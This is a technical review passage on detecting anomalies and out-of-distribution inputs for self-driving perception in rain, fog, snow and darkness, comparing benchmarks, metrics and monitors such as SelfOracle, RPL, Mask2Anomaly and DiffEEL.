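The stop-sign study by Vassilev and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the only one of these that sets a pass mark tied to safety. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h while five pre-trained object detectors try to detect it. The system passes if the detectors' average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance, and the confidence then stays at or above that level. The first set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather and more obstructions.

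Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun reduced performance the most. Occlusion caused a failure even in clear weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, average confidence was about zero at 25.55 m and reached 0.75 only at 13.55 m, too late to stop.

The pass mark has a flaw, though. The researchers calculate the stopping distance in metres as

d = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second, their formula gives about 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). They kept the dry distance in every scenario, including those with heavy rain. A system that recognised the sign 30 m away in a downpour would therefore pass, even though the car would slide past the sign. A tolerated loss has to take account of what the weather does to the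 car as well as to the sensor.

The study also uses disagreement among the five detectors to estimate uncertainty, but the real-world trials showed that this can fail when all five make the same mistake. The researchers made two drives with a person standing partly in front of a real sign. At 40 km/h, all five detectors gave the sign a confidence of about zero at the stopping distance, so an anomaly score based on their disagreement would have been low when the car needed a warning. On the slower drive, average confidence climbed above 0.75, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, and then recovered. A test on separate still images could easily miss a temporary drop like this.

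### How closely artificial corruption matches the real thing

For Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, the match between simulated and real sensor anomalies was the main question. They drove a car with a camera, a LiDAR and two radars around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24. The benchmark has 151 sequences of about 20 seconds, or 10,117 frames, in three parts:

- clean recordings
- real recordings with snow, fog, strong light, tunnels, blurred images or misaligned sensors
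- clean recordings that four published programs corrupted to imitate those conditions

The third part, which the researchers call simulated, is artificial corruption as this report uses the term. None of the parts includes rain. The researchers trained car detectors on the clean recordings and compared the scores on the other two parts. In the table, higher scores are better, and a range shows the spread of scores across the different programs.

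| Condition | LiDAR, real | LiDAR, artificial | Camera, real | Camera, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 | 25.2 | 21.8–38.8 |
| Moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 | 9.1 | 15.4–38.8 |
| Fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 7.9 | 22.7–38.8 |

Wang and colleagues consider a score on artificial data good if it is within 30% of the score on real data. In fog, the artificial LiDAR score is 35% too low, and the closest camera score is 187% too high. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the programs overstate the damage to LiDAR and understate the damage to cameras.

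But the top camera score is 38.8 for snow, fog, strong light and misalignment alike, which suggests that one program left the images unchanged and that 38.8 is the score on clean images. By the same reasoning, the clean LiDAR score would be about 33.2. If so, the LiDAR detector did far better in real moderate snow than on the clean scans that the programs started from. Snow doesn't improve LiDAR, so the real snow scenes must have been easier. The gap in the table therefore reflects both the programs' errors and differences between streets, and nobody can separate the two from these figures.

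Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested a large number of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes to see whether those that do well on artificial corruption also do well on ACDC's real bad weather. Across 15 kinds of corruption, none of which imitates rain, the correlation was 0.76. It was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night.

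Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather, although they concede that fog and darkness are weak spots. This conclusion goes too far, because a correlation shows that models rank in a similar order, and it would be just as high if artificial corruption understated every model's drop in score by half. They also correlated the scores instead of the drops, so a model that is good at everything does well in both artificial and real conditions. Artificial corruption may help a developer choose between two detectors, but it doesn't show how many more objects the chosen one will miss in real fog.

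Training results give some indirect evidence that artificial corruptions have something in common with weather. When Lambertenghi and colleagues trained SegFormer further on perturbed images, its IoU rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain and from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog. However, the rain and fog were also computer-generated. IoU in good weather rose too, from 0.66 to 0.72, so part of the gain may come from training on more road images.

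### What a sound test needs

A sound test compares a detector's performance on clean and degraded versions of the same scenes. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) give a good example in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, where they add several levels of artificial fog to Lost & Found, a set of road images with small obstacles. Their framework also has one branch for unknown objects and another for unfamiliar images, so testers can check separately whether a system detects the obstacle and whether it detects the fog.

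Tests should express severity as a physical quantity, such as rain rate in millimetres per hour, visibility in metres, or the share of the lens covered by mud. LISA does this with rain rates, but the perturbation study uses five visual levels and CARLA uses values like "66.67% precipitation". A developer can't turn results on those two scales into a rule about when the car should slow down or stop.

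A test needs to apply the same degradation to scenes with and without anomalies. If a tester compares images of boxes on wet roads with images of empty dry roads, a program that detects only rain would get a perfect AUROC. If the boxes are on dry roads and the empty roads are wet, a detector that finds every box may still get a low AUROC, because rain raises the anomaly scores of the empty roads. A box also becomes too easy to find if the tester pastes it into an image after adding rain, because it is then the only sharp object in the picture.

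Finally, the test should fix the alarm threshold beforehand and count misses and false alarms separately. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* does something similar for ordinary object detection. It tests whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover missed objects, and reports the resulting false detections. The invented detector from the first section shows why one metric isn't enough. If rain shifts all its scores by the same amount while the threshold stays at 0.5, misses can fall while false alarms rise, or the reverse, depending on the direction of the shift.

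| Condition | Misses (of 50 anomalies) | False alarms (in 950 normal frames) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 | 40 | 0.95 |
| Rain adds 0.2 to every score | 2 | 200 | 0.95 |
| Rain subtracts 0.3 from every score | 20 | 10 | 0.95 |

The order of the scores stays the same, so AUROC, AP and FPR95 don't change. A tester who reported only those three metrics would conclude that rain has no effect on this detector, even though the detector raises five times as many false alarms in one case and misses twice as many anomalies in the other.

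## Whether bad weather is itself an anomaly

Before counting false alarms in the rain, a tester has to decide whether rain is itself an anomaly. Researchers disagree about this, and the choice can reverse a result. For example, counting rain as an anomaly would change the rating of a monitor that flags every wet image from nearly useless to perfect.

### The two positions

The argument for treating unfamiliar rain as an anomaly has four steps:

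1. Tests show how accurate a network is on data like the test data.
2. Heavy rain produces images unlike any in the training or test data.
3. Nobody therefore knows how accurate the network is in heavy rain, and it may be badly wrong.
4. A car shouldn't rely on outputs of unknown accuracy, so an alarm is correct even before anything goes wrong.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) reason this way in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, and one of their simulated drives shows the danger. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. Its average error was about half a metre in the light rain of its training data. As the rain grew heavier, the error reached almost 11 metres, and the self-driving car crashed.

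The argument for treating rain as normal also has four steps:

1. Rain is an ordinary part of driving, and a car that treats it as an emergency is of little use.
2. Rain changes how things look but not what they are.
3. A network can learn to recognise familiar things despite the change.
4. An alarm that sounds throughout a shower says nothing about the sofa on the road, and people who hear it constantly will start to ignore it.

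On this view, an alarm set off by bad weather is false, and it also hides real dangers. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) apply this idea by training a segmentation network to cope with changed conditions and be uncertain only about unknown objects. They train it on generated images that combine both.

The argument for the alarm equates unknown accuracy with poor accuracy, but drizzle may not reduce accuracy even if the training data had none. The argument against the alarm depends on what a network can learn, and the network in the car may not have learned it. For example, the object detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear images scored lower in real rain, although part of the drop is probably due to different streets.

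Specifying what the alarm is for resolves much of the disagreement. An alarm about the weather can help a car decide whether to keep driving, because that decision depends on whether its perception still works, regardless of where in the image the problem lies. But an alarm that covers the whole wet road doesn't help the car steer around an object, because it doesn't show where the object is.

The literature is inconsistent about whether bad weather counts as an anomaly. The 2022 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues excludes anomalies at the sensor level but includes domain shifts, and it lists the LiDAR rain detector described earlier. In his dissertation, Bogdoll defines an external anomaly as something in the car's surroundings that is improbable given the training data. Heavy rain meets this definition if the training data were recorded in dry weather. But his detection methods detect only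 anomalies that have a location in the image or scan, which excludes weather.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Alarm about driving conditions? | Alarm about an object? |
|---|---|---|
| Light rain, perception unaffected | No | No |
| Sofa in heavy rain | Yes, if the rain degrades perception | Yes |
| Spray that looks like an obstacle | Yes, if the software mistakes it for one | No |
| Flooded road | Yes | Yes, at the water |
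| Familiar car hidden by fog | Yes | None possible from the hidden car's pixels |

Light rain is a reason not to treat everything unfamiliar as an anomaly. If the training data include only dry weather, light rain is unfamiliar, but an alarm would only make the car slow down or stop unnecessarily. It would be sensible to sound the alarm only when the rain is heavy enough to cause errors, but that rule tests for expected error instead of unfamiliarity.

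A monitor needs separate alarms for heavy rain and for a sofa on the road. If it gives the whole image one score and the rain has already pushed that score over the threshold, the sofa won't trigger a new alarm. Raising the threshold so that rain doesn't trigger the alarm would also make the monitor less sensitive to a sofa on a dry road.

Spray behind a lorry is harmless and common, so an object alarm would be false and might cause needless braking. However, if the perception software reports the spray as a solid obstacle, Bogdoll calls this an internal anomaly, an error that arises within the system even if something outside triggers it. The car should check the detection against radar data or later frames before it brakes hard.

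A flooded road is the hardest case for treating weather as normal, because the weather has created something the car must avoid. It also contradicts the assumption that weather changes only how a scene looks. Deep water can look much like a familiar wet road, so the monitor may give it a low anomaly score even though the car can't drive through it.

A car in fog is an ordinary object, so it is not a semantic anomaly, and if the fog hides it completely, the camera records nothing to score. The only useful warning is an alarm about the fog. An input-novelty monitor raises that alarm only if fog was rare or absent in its training data. If the developers included plenty of dense fog, the monitor raises no alarm even when the fog blocks the camera's view, so a degradation detector is needed.

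### How an input-novelty monitor works

SelfOracle's reconstruction network is called an autoencoder. Because its training images show only normal driving, it gets good at rebuilding dry roads and has no practice with snow. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

d(x, x′) = Σ (x − x′)² / (W · H · C)

The sum runs over every pixel and colour channel, W and H are the image's width and height, and C is the number of channels. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the normal scores. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* gives an example with a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. The average normal score is then 15/392 = 0.038, and 5% of normal images should score above the threshold of 0.056. SelfOracle also averages the scores of several recent images, so that one odd frame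 doesn't set off the alarm.

Such a score is much better at detecting weather than objects. Suppose a sofa covers 1% of the image and the autoencoder rebuilds it with a squared error of 0.2 per pixel (both figures are invented) instead of 0.038. The image's score rises by 0.01 × (0.2 − 0.038) = 0.0016, to about 0.040, far below the threshold. Rain that increased the error of every pixel by half would raise the score to 0.057 and set off the alarm on an empty road.

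Other monitors measure distance in a learned feature space, like the LiDAR rain detector from 2021. Cai and Koutsoukos train their network φ on normal camera images alone, placing them close to a fixed point c. The score of a new image x is its squared distance from that point:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network doesn't have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore details that vary in normal driving, but its developers can't be sure that it ignores only harmless ones.

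Cai and Koutsoukos turn each score into a p-value, the share of 2,040 separate normal images that score at least as high. This is a form of conformal calibration. A p-value of 0.01 means only about 20 of those images looked as strange. The monitor raises an alarm when enough recent p-values are small. They also built an autoencoder version, which makes several slightly different reconstructions of each image and combines their p-values.

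### The early simulator tests

The SelfOracle study trained three driving networks in sunny weather in the Udacity simulator, then ran each one on three tracks in eight conditions, for 72 simulations in total. The conditions were normal weather, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. The intensity rose and fell during each drive. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road, and a prediction counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the failure.

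Weather was the test condition, but an alarm in heavy rain still counted as false if the car stayed on the road. The table gives results for the version with a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution for the compressed image.

| | Threshold set for 5% false alarms | Threshold set for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
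| False alarm rate, unfamiliar conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False alarm rate, normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 28% | 32% |

The thresholds worked as intended in normal conditions but not in unfamiliar ones. At the 5% setting, 1,027 alarms were false, more than two for every correct one. The paper's introduction reports the 77% success rate alongside a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving, but the results table gives a false alarm rate of 4.6% at that setting.

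Another version of SelfOracle predicted each image from the preceding ones. It ranked dangerous moments about as well as the variational autoencoder, with the best average precision of all the versions (0.33 against 0.32), but its threshold at the 5% setting was far too high, so it predicted only 10% of failures. Still, Stocco and colleagues showed that a monitor trained without any examples of failure could predict many failures, and their best versions predicted more than twice as many as DeepRoad, an earlier method.

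Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. The car approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away at 90–100 km/h. CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images used values from 0 to 20. The researchers counted any value above 20 as an anomaly, whether or not the braking system failed.

The setting stayed at or below 20 in 108 of the 200 drives and went above it in the other 92. Both monitors detected all 92, with at most two false alarms in the other 108. On average, they took 12 to 21 frames, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, to detect that the setting had passed 20. A car at 95 km/h travels 16 to 27 m in that time, which matters because the obstacle was only 100 m away at the start.

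These results are impressive but narrow. The researchers' formula for rain capped the setting at 60, so the test didn't include CARLA's heaviest precipitation. The rain changed only the images, not the road's grip. The researchers also searched for alarm settings that gave a short delay, apparently on the same 200 drives, so the monitors could do worse on new ones.

The autoencoder was too slow when it made 20 reconstructions of each image, because this took about 75 milliseconds and a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds. The feature-distance monitor needed only about 2 milliseconds per image.

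The autoencoder also reacted to a harmless novelty, a speed limit sign. During a drive in normal rain, it reconstructed the sign poorly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed the sign. The sign affected the feature-distance monitor less, which Cai and Koutsoukos attribute to the monitor's use of several successive images.

### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Keser and colleagues extracted features with pre-trained vision networks from four families, and their tests included real photographs of bad weather. Of the methods they tried for modelling normal data, a normalizing flow often worked best. This is a network that converts the training features into a simple bell-shaped distribution, which makes the probability density of a new image easy to calculate.

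The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that two of these monitors missed when they accepted 95% of normal images. Grounding DINO and CLIP are networks trained on images paired with text, but the monitors use only the part of each network that processes images.

| Test images | Grounding DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Weak artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
| Strong artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
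| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |
| Small obstacles on the road (Lost and Found) | 16% | 37% |

Real rain was among the hardest conditions to detect. The Grounding DINO monitor missed none of the images with artificial rain, probably because those images showed drops on the lens, while the real ones showed rain only in the scene. A missed rain image is harmless if the perception software still works in that rain, but the table doesn't show how often it did.

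The monitor based on Grounding DINO also detected most of the images with obstacles, so its features capture more than weather. It may have detected some of them because the streets looked different, since the obstacle images and the normal images come from separate datasets.

Other scores respond to weather but fail to detect objects. GradNorm, an older method that uses the segmentation network's gradients, had an AUROC of 0.98 for strong artificial fog and 0.99 for artificial rain. Its AUROC for artificial objects added to street scenes was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so testing it only on weather would overstate how well it detects anomalies in general.

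Other recent monitors check the car's plan. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, study Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and then outputs a path. Their monitor uses a language model to rate how well the explanation, the path and the path's position in the lane match, and raises an alarm when they don't.

They compared this monitor with SelfOracle, which they retrained on 125,969 images from a newer simulator. The test had 100 plans, nine of them unsafe. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the new monitor flagged seven unsafe plans and 18 of the 91 safe ones. SelfOracle flagged three unsafe plans and 16 safe ones with a simple autoencoder. With a variational autoencoder, it flagged no unsafe plans and three safe ones. Checking the plan therefore caught more than twice as many unsafe plans as checking the image with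 the simple autoencoder, at a similar false alarm rate.

Nine unsafe plans are too few for a firm ranking. The comparison also left out the one-third of Alpamayo's explanations that were unreliable, most of them because they described the scene wrongly, and it didn't test the effect of weather. The language model doesn't see the camera images, so raindrops can't set off its alarm directly. But if rain hides a pedestrian from Alpamayo, the path may match the explanation and still be dangerous. Two of the nine unsafe plans matched their explanations.

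*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The model receives the front camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. The developers choose an acceptable failure rate α, and calibration is meant to keep the probability of missing an unsafe path at or below α.

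This guarantee assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the situations the car meets. If all the examples are from dry roads, the guarantee doesn't extend to a downpour, even if the model's judgements are sensible. The developers would have to include rain in the calibration data or supplement the safety monitor with one that detects when conditions no longer match that data.

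### Novelty is not the same as error

The main objection to input-novelty monitors is that they answer the wrong question. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should raise an alarm when the network is wrong, whether or not the input is new. If f(x) is the network's output and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the perfect monitor is

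m(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise

where 1 means an alarm. A perfect novelty detector differs from this in two ways. It raises false alarms on new inputs that the network handles correctly, such as light rain. It also stays silent on familiar inputs that the network gets wrong, such as a pedestrian missed on a dry road.

Novelty is also hard to define for gradual changes. In one of their examples, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the original pictures to 80%, 55% and 38% as the researchers brightened them in three steps. Nothing in the pictures determines how bright they must be to count as anomalies. The same is true of how heavy rain must be. The limit of 20 that Cai and Koutsoukos used reflects their choice of training data, not a point at which braking became unsafe.

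To measure the mismatch, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by giving it the correct labels. They tested it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Even when the images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It did worse on images with changed brightness, blur or coarse pixels, where many of its alarms were also unnecessary because the network had classified the images correctly. The images were small pictures of single objects and house numbers, so the percentages don't apply to driving, but the same kinds of missed errors and unnecessary alarms can occur there.

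Cai and Koutsoukos found the same gap when they painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving program. Their method detected the lines in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. If its novelty alarms were treated as crash predictions, about a third of them would be false.

Novelty is still a useful clue to error. The survey by Bogdoll and colleagues describes an autoencoder whose measure of unfamiliarity closely tracked a segmentation network's loss of accuracy across datasets. It needed a batch of images, so it could be more useful for assessing the last minute of driving than the current frame. The link seems weaker for single images. In the filtering test by Keser and colleagues, discarding the least familiar 75% of images from Indian roads raised one network's average IoU only from 44% to 49%, which is too small a gain to justify discarding three-quarters of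 a car's images.

Many researchers have accepted the objection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions, partly because the boundary of the training distribution is vague. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes confidence scores like SelfOracle's as only a proxy for true uncertainty. The monitors may need little change, since developers can test whether the same score detects errors instead of novelty.

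A car can still drive properly after a wrong output, though. In the perturbation tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, stray bright and dark pixels ruined the segmentation but hardly affected the driving. Failure of the driving task is therefore a better target for a detector, and SelfOracle's developers scored their monitor against it. They point out that it is easy to see when a car has left the road, even in a new situation where nobody knows the one correct steering angle.

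Predicting driving failure also has drawbacks. Different driving programs fail in different situations, so developers must retest the monitor after every major update. Failures are also rare and dangerous to collect, so these tests take place in simulators. An input-novelty monitor needs only normal data and can give some warning of conditions in which nobody has yet seen the car fail.

Luck can also make a correct alarm seem false. If a car drives through dense fog at full speed and meets nothing, a test like SelfOracle's would count an alarm as false because the car did not fail. But a stopped car in the fog would have caused a crash. In a simulator, testers can repeat the drive with a stopped car at different points in the fog and count the alarm as correct if the share of crashes exceeds a limit they set beforehand.

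## Finding unknown objects in rain, fog and darkness

In bad weather, a pixel-level detector has a harder task than an input-novelty monitor because it must give a high anomaly score to a box on a wet road and a low score to the road around it. Detectors calculate these scores in several ways, and rain and darkness disrupt each method differently.

### How a pixel gets its score

The simplest method uses the segmentation network's own doubt. For each pixel, the network produces one raw output z, called a logit, for every known class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), and the anomaly score is

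1 − max pᵢ

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all of them fall by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so a pixel that barely resembles anything can look as certain as a clear view of the road. Energy scores use the overall strength of the logits instead:

E = log Σ exp(zᵢ)

A high E means at least one known class received a high score, so −E can be the anomaly score. (Some papers define energy with the opposite sign.) A third option is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the network divides its probability among several classes.

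The table shows how the scores behave for a network with three classes. The logits are invented.

| Pixel | Logits (road, car, building) | 1 − max p | −E | H | H − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road by day | 8, 2, 1 | 0.003 | −8.00 | 0.02 | −7.98 |
| Dark road | 4, −2, −3 | 0.003 | −4.00 | 0.02 | −3.98 |
| Wet road with reflections | 3, 1.5, 1 | 0.26 | −3.31 | 0.75 | −2.55 |
| Box on the road | 3, 2.5, 1 | 0.43 | −3.55 | 0.88 | −2.67 |

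In the dark, the response for every class is weaker, but the response for road is still by far the strongest. The road's softmax score doesn't change, while its energy score moves most of the way towards the box's. When the road is wet, reflections make it look partly like a car. This raises all the anomaly scores, and the road is now more anomalous than the box by energy score.

In outlier exposure, developers train the network on stand-ins for unknown objects to try to stop it from confidently labelling a sofa as a car. They usually take these objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes images. PEBAL, from 2022, retrains the whole network so that the pasted objects get anomalous energy scores. RPL, from 2023, freezes the network and trains a small extra module, which protects the network's accuracy on familiar classes.

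The pasted objects rarely match the lighting and texture of the street, so a detector can do well in training by flagging anything with an unusual texture. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) call this texture bias in *LARAD*. Wet asphalt and a black sky are also unusual compared with the daytime streets in Cityscapes. Gao and colleagues found that RPL was highly uncertain about both unknown objects and familiar ones that just looked different, such as cars in a new colour.

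Mask2Anomaly and RbA score regions instead of separate pixels. Both build on Mask2Former, a network that proposes a set of regions, often 100. Each region i has a probability cᵢₖ for every class k and a map mᵢ of how strongly each pixel x belongs to it. Mask2Anomaly's score is

1 − maxₖ Σᵢ cᵢₖ · mᵢ(x)

If one region covers a pixel with strength 0.9 and is road with probability 0.95, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. RbA ("rejected by all") works similarly.

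Working with regions removes much of the speckle from the score map, but mistakes also cover whole regions. If the road region ends where the headlights fade, all the asphalt beyond can get a high score. If the road region extends over a box in the fog, the box gets the road's low score.

### Bad weather makes ordinary pixels look strange

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) used an image generator to add the same 25 kinds of object, including sheep, cardboard boxes and dumped furniture, to three sets of real street images. The sets were Cityscapes, images of Indian roads, and ACDC, which has real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Using the same kinds of object in each set was meant to separate the difficulty of the object from the difficulty of the background.

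The table compares detectors trained on pasted COCO objects with detectors trained on the same object classes drawn into the scene by the generator.

| Detector and training objects | AP, Cityscapes | AP, ACDC | FPR95, Cityscapes | FPR95, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly, pasted | 93.9% | 72.8% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Mask2Anomaly, generated | 94.7% | 72.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| RPL, pasted | 88.4% | 65.4% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
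| RPL, generated | 94.3% | 81.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

More realistic objects helped RPL a lot in bad conditions but did not help Mask2Anomaly. RbA without outlier exposure failed worst, with an FPR95 of 3.7% on Cityscapes and 90% on ACDC. Weather is probably not the only cause of these losses. On the Indian roads, the AP of Mask2Anomaly with pasted objects was 85.5%, so unfamiliar streets alone can lower AP by several points.

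The objects scored very high in every set, but the scores of ordinary pixels rose as the images became less like Cityscapes. Mask2Anomaly gave the night sky a particularly high score. With a fixed alarm threshold, this would mean more false alarms. The test is less informative about missed objects, because the generator adapts an object's lighting to the scene but nothing in the method makes it fade a distant box as real fog would.

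De Jorge and colleagues conclude that anomaly tests should avoid such shifts, because cars will operate in areas that their training data represent well. This argument is reasonable for location, since a company can keep its cars in one city, but weak for weather, since that city can still have fog.

A simulated benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, because the same rendering program produces the scenes for every level of weather. In *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained segmentation networks on normal weather, left out nine classes, including cows, bears and garbage bags, and tested whether the softmax score could pick out the missing classes. For DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, AUROC fell from 0.86 without bad weather to 0.63 in medium-intensity rain, snow or fog and 0.60 at high intensity. SegFormer started at the same level and fell to 0.74 and then 0.66. For both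 networks, most of the drop occurred by medium intensity.

Segmentation also got worse across the same three sets of images. DeepLabv3+'s average IoU for the classes it was trained on fell from 57% to 32% and then 19%, so the network must have mislabelled many of the ordinary pixels with high scores. An alarm at those pixels would correctly signal a labelling error, but it wouldn't help the car find the garbage bag.

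### ComsAmy, a test with real photographs

ComsAmy is the most direct test of pixel-level detectors in real bad weather. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, collected its 468 photographs from the internet, 250 taken in clear weather and 218 taken at night or in rain, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms. The photographs show 48 types of anomaly, including animals, obstacles and odd vehicles, in seven kinds of landscape from city streets to deserts and polar regions.

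| Method | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 32.9% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% | 21.3% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% | 49.7% | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL | 72.9% | 52.3% | 31.5% | 54.1% |

Xia and colleagues propose DiffEEL as a remedy. Even with it, Mask2Anomaly would have to flag more than half of all normal pixels in the adverse images to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, and no car could drive with such a threshold. The softmax score barely works in these images. Its AP is 19.3%, while random scores would have an AP of about 13% if anomalies fill a similar share of the pixels as in ComsAmy (13.02%).

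Xia and colleagues also averaged the results of RPL and Mask2Anomaly for each condition. The two detectors held up fairly well at night and in frost and fog, but did much worse in sandstorms, blizzards and rain. This ranking is tentative because there were only 218 images across the six conditions, an average of 36 each.

Fog may have done surprisingly little harm because the objects were large. In a full-HD image, 13% of the pixels would fill a square about 520 pixels wide. An animal that large is usually close to the camera, where fog hides little. In the earlier example of fog with 200 m visibility, only 22% of the contrast remained at 100 m, but 86% would remain at 10 m. ComsAmy's fog results may therefore be too optimistic for a box far down the road.

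### How DiffEEL works

DiffEEL changes the training objects, the anomaly score and the training loss. To make better stand-ins for unknown objects, it uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to create an object from a text prompt, such as one for a dog in the wild. A second network cuts out the object, and a third chooses a place for it in a Cityscapes image and adjusts its size and lighting. The final training set contained 25,051 generated objects and 19,449 from COCO, about as many in total as in RPL's original training.

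The second part combines entropy and energy into one score:

S = α · H − E

Xia and colleagues set α to 1, which gives the last column of the invented table above. The combination helps when the network responds weakly to a familiar surface but still classifies it confidently. The dark road and the box are only 0.45 apart on the energy score, but 1.31 apart on the combined score. Even with the combined score, the wet road with reflections scores higher than the box, because the network is uncertain about the road's class.

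The third part is a training loss that turns a pixel's energy into the probability that the pixel is an anomaly. It penalises the most misleading pixels hardest, whether they belong to unknown objects that look familiar or familiar surfaces that look strange.

Xia and colleagues report average gains of about 4.96 percentage points in AP and 9.87 points in FPR95 across ComsAmy and the public benchmarks. On ComsAmy alone, the gains were 5.4 and 14.8 points. They also added the parts to RPL one at a time:

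| Version of RPL | AP, all of ComsAmy | FPR95, all of ComsAmy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4% | 50.7% |
| With generated objects | 63.9% | 43.0% |
| With the combined score as well | 66.0% | 39.8% |
| With the new loss as well | 66.1% | 38.8% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the generated objects. With a quarter as many of these objects, the complete method reached an AP of only 62.3%, and its FPR95 of 48.8% was hardly better than the original's.

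DiffEEL is a good general improvement, but it doesn't specifically address bad weather. It adds new objects to the training images and leaves the streets behind them unchanged, so the network still never trains on rain or snow. Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL had an AP 20 points lower in adverse conditions than in clear weather, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a noticeable gap remains.

### ClimaOoD, with generated streets and weather

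The natural next step is to generate the weather too. *ClimaOoD* introduces a program called ClimaDrive, which builds each picture in four steps:

1. It takes a map of a real street from BDD100K that gives the class of every pixel, along with a text description of the scene, the weather and the time of day.
2. Stable Diffusion draws a new street from the description. An add-on called ControlNet makes it follow the map, so the road and buildings stay in place while the weather changes.
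3. A placement network chooses where an unknown object could stand. It learns from 64 candidate boxes on the drivable part of the map, with larger boxes closer to the camera.
4. The generator fills a chosen box with an object such as a dog or sofa, and a segmentation program outlines the object to produce the correct answer for each pixel.

The resulting training set has 10,230 images with 93 kinds of anomaly. It covers clear, rainy, foggy, snowy, cloudy and night scenes in six settings, such as city streets, motorways and tunnels. The developers picked 1,200 of these images by hand as a test set. Anyone who trains a detector on this set has to remove those images first, or the test will be too easy.

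To check realism, the developers ran a segmentation network on their images and on real photographs of anomalies from an existing benchmark. The network's uncertainty behaved similarly on both, with a correlation of 0.86. However, the real photographs show mostly clear weather and some snow, so this comparison provides little evidence about whether the generated rain and fog are realistic.

The paper's introduction reports that average FPR95 rises from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in adverse weather. Its detailed results don't support those figures. They list four detectors in six settings, and averaging the settings gives this:

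| Detector | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 78.9% | 77.5% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| RbA | 49.8% | 48.1% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 59.8% | 58.5% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| UNO | 79.8% | 78.4% | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Average | 67.1% | 65.6% | 14.5% | 15.4% |

UNO is a 2024 detector with an extra output for unknown objects. By these figures, bad weather raises FPR95 by about one percentage point, not three. The setting matters far more than the weather. RPL's AP in clear weather is 87% in car parks and 70% in tunnels, a gap more than ten times its average loss in bad weather.

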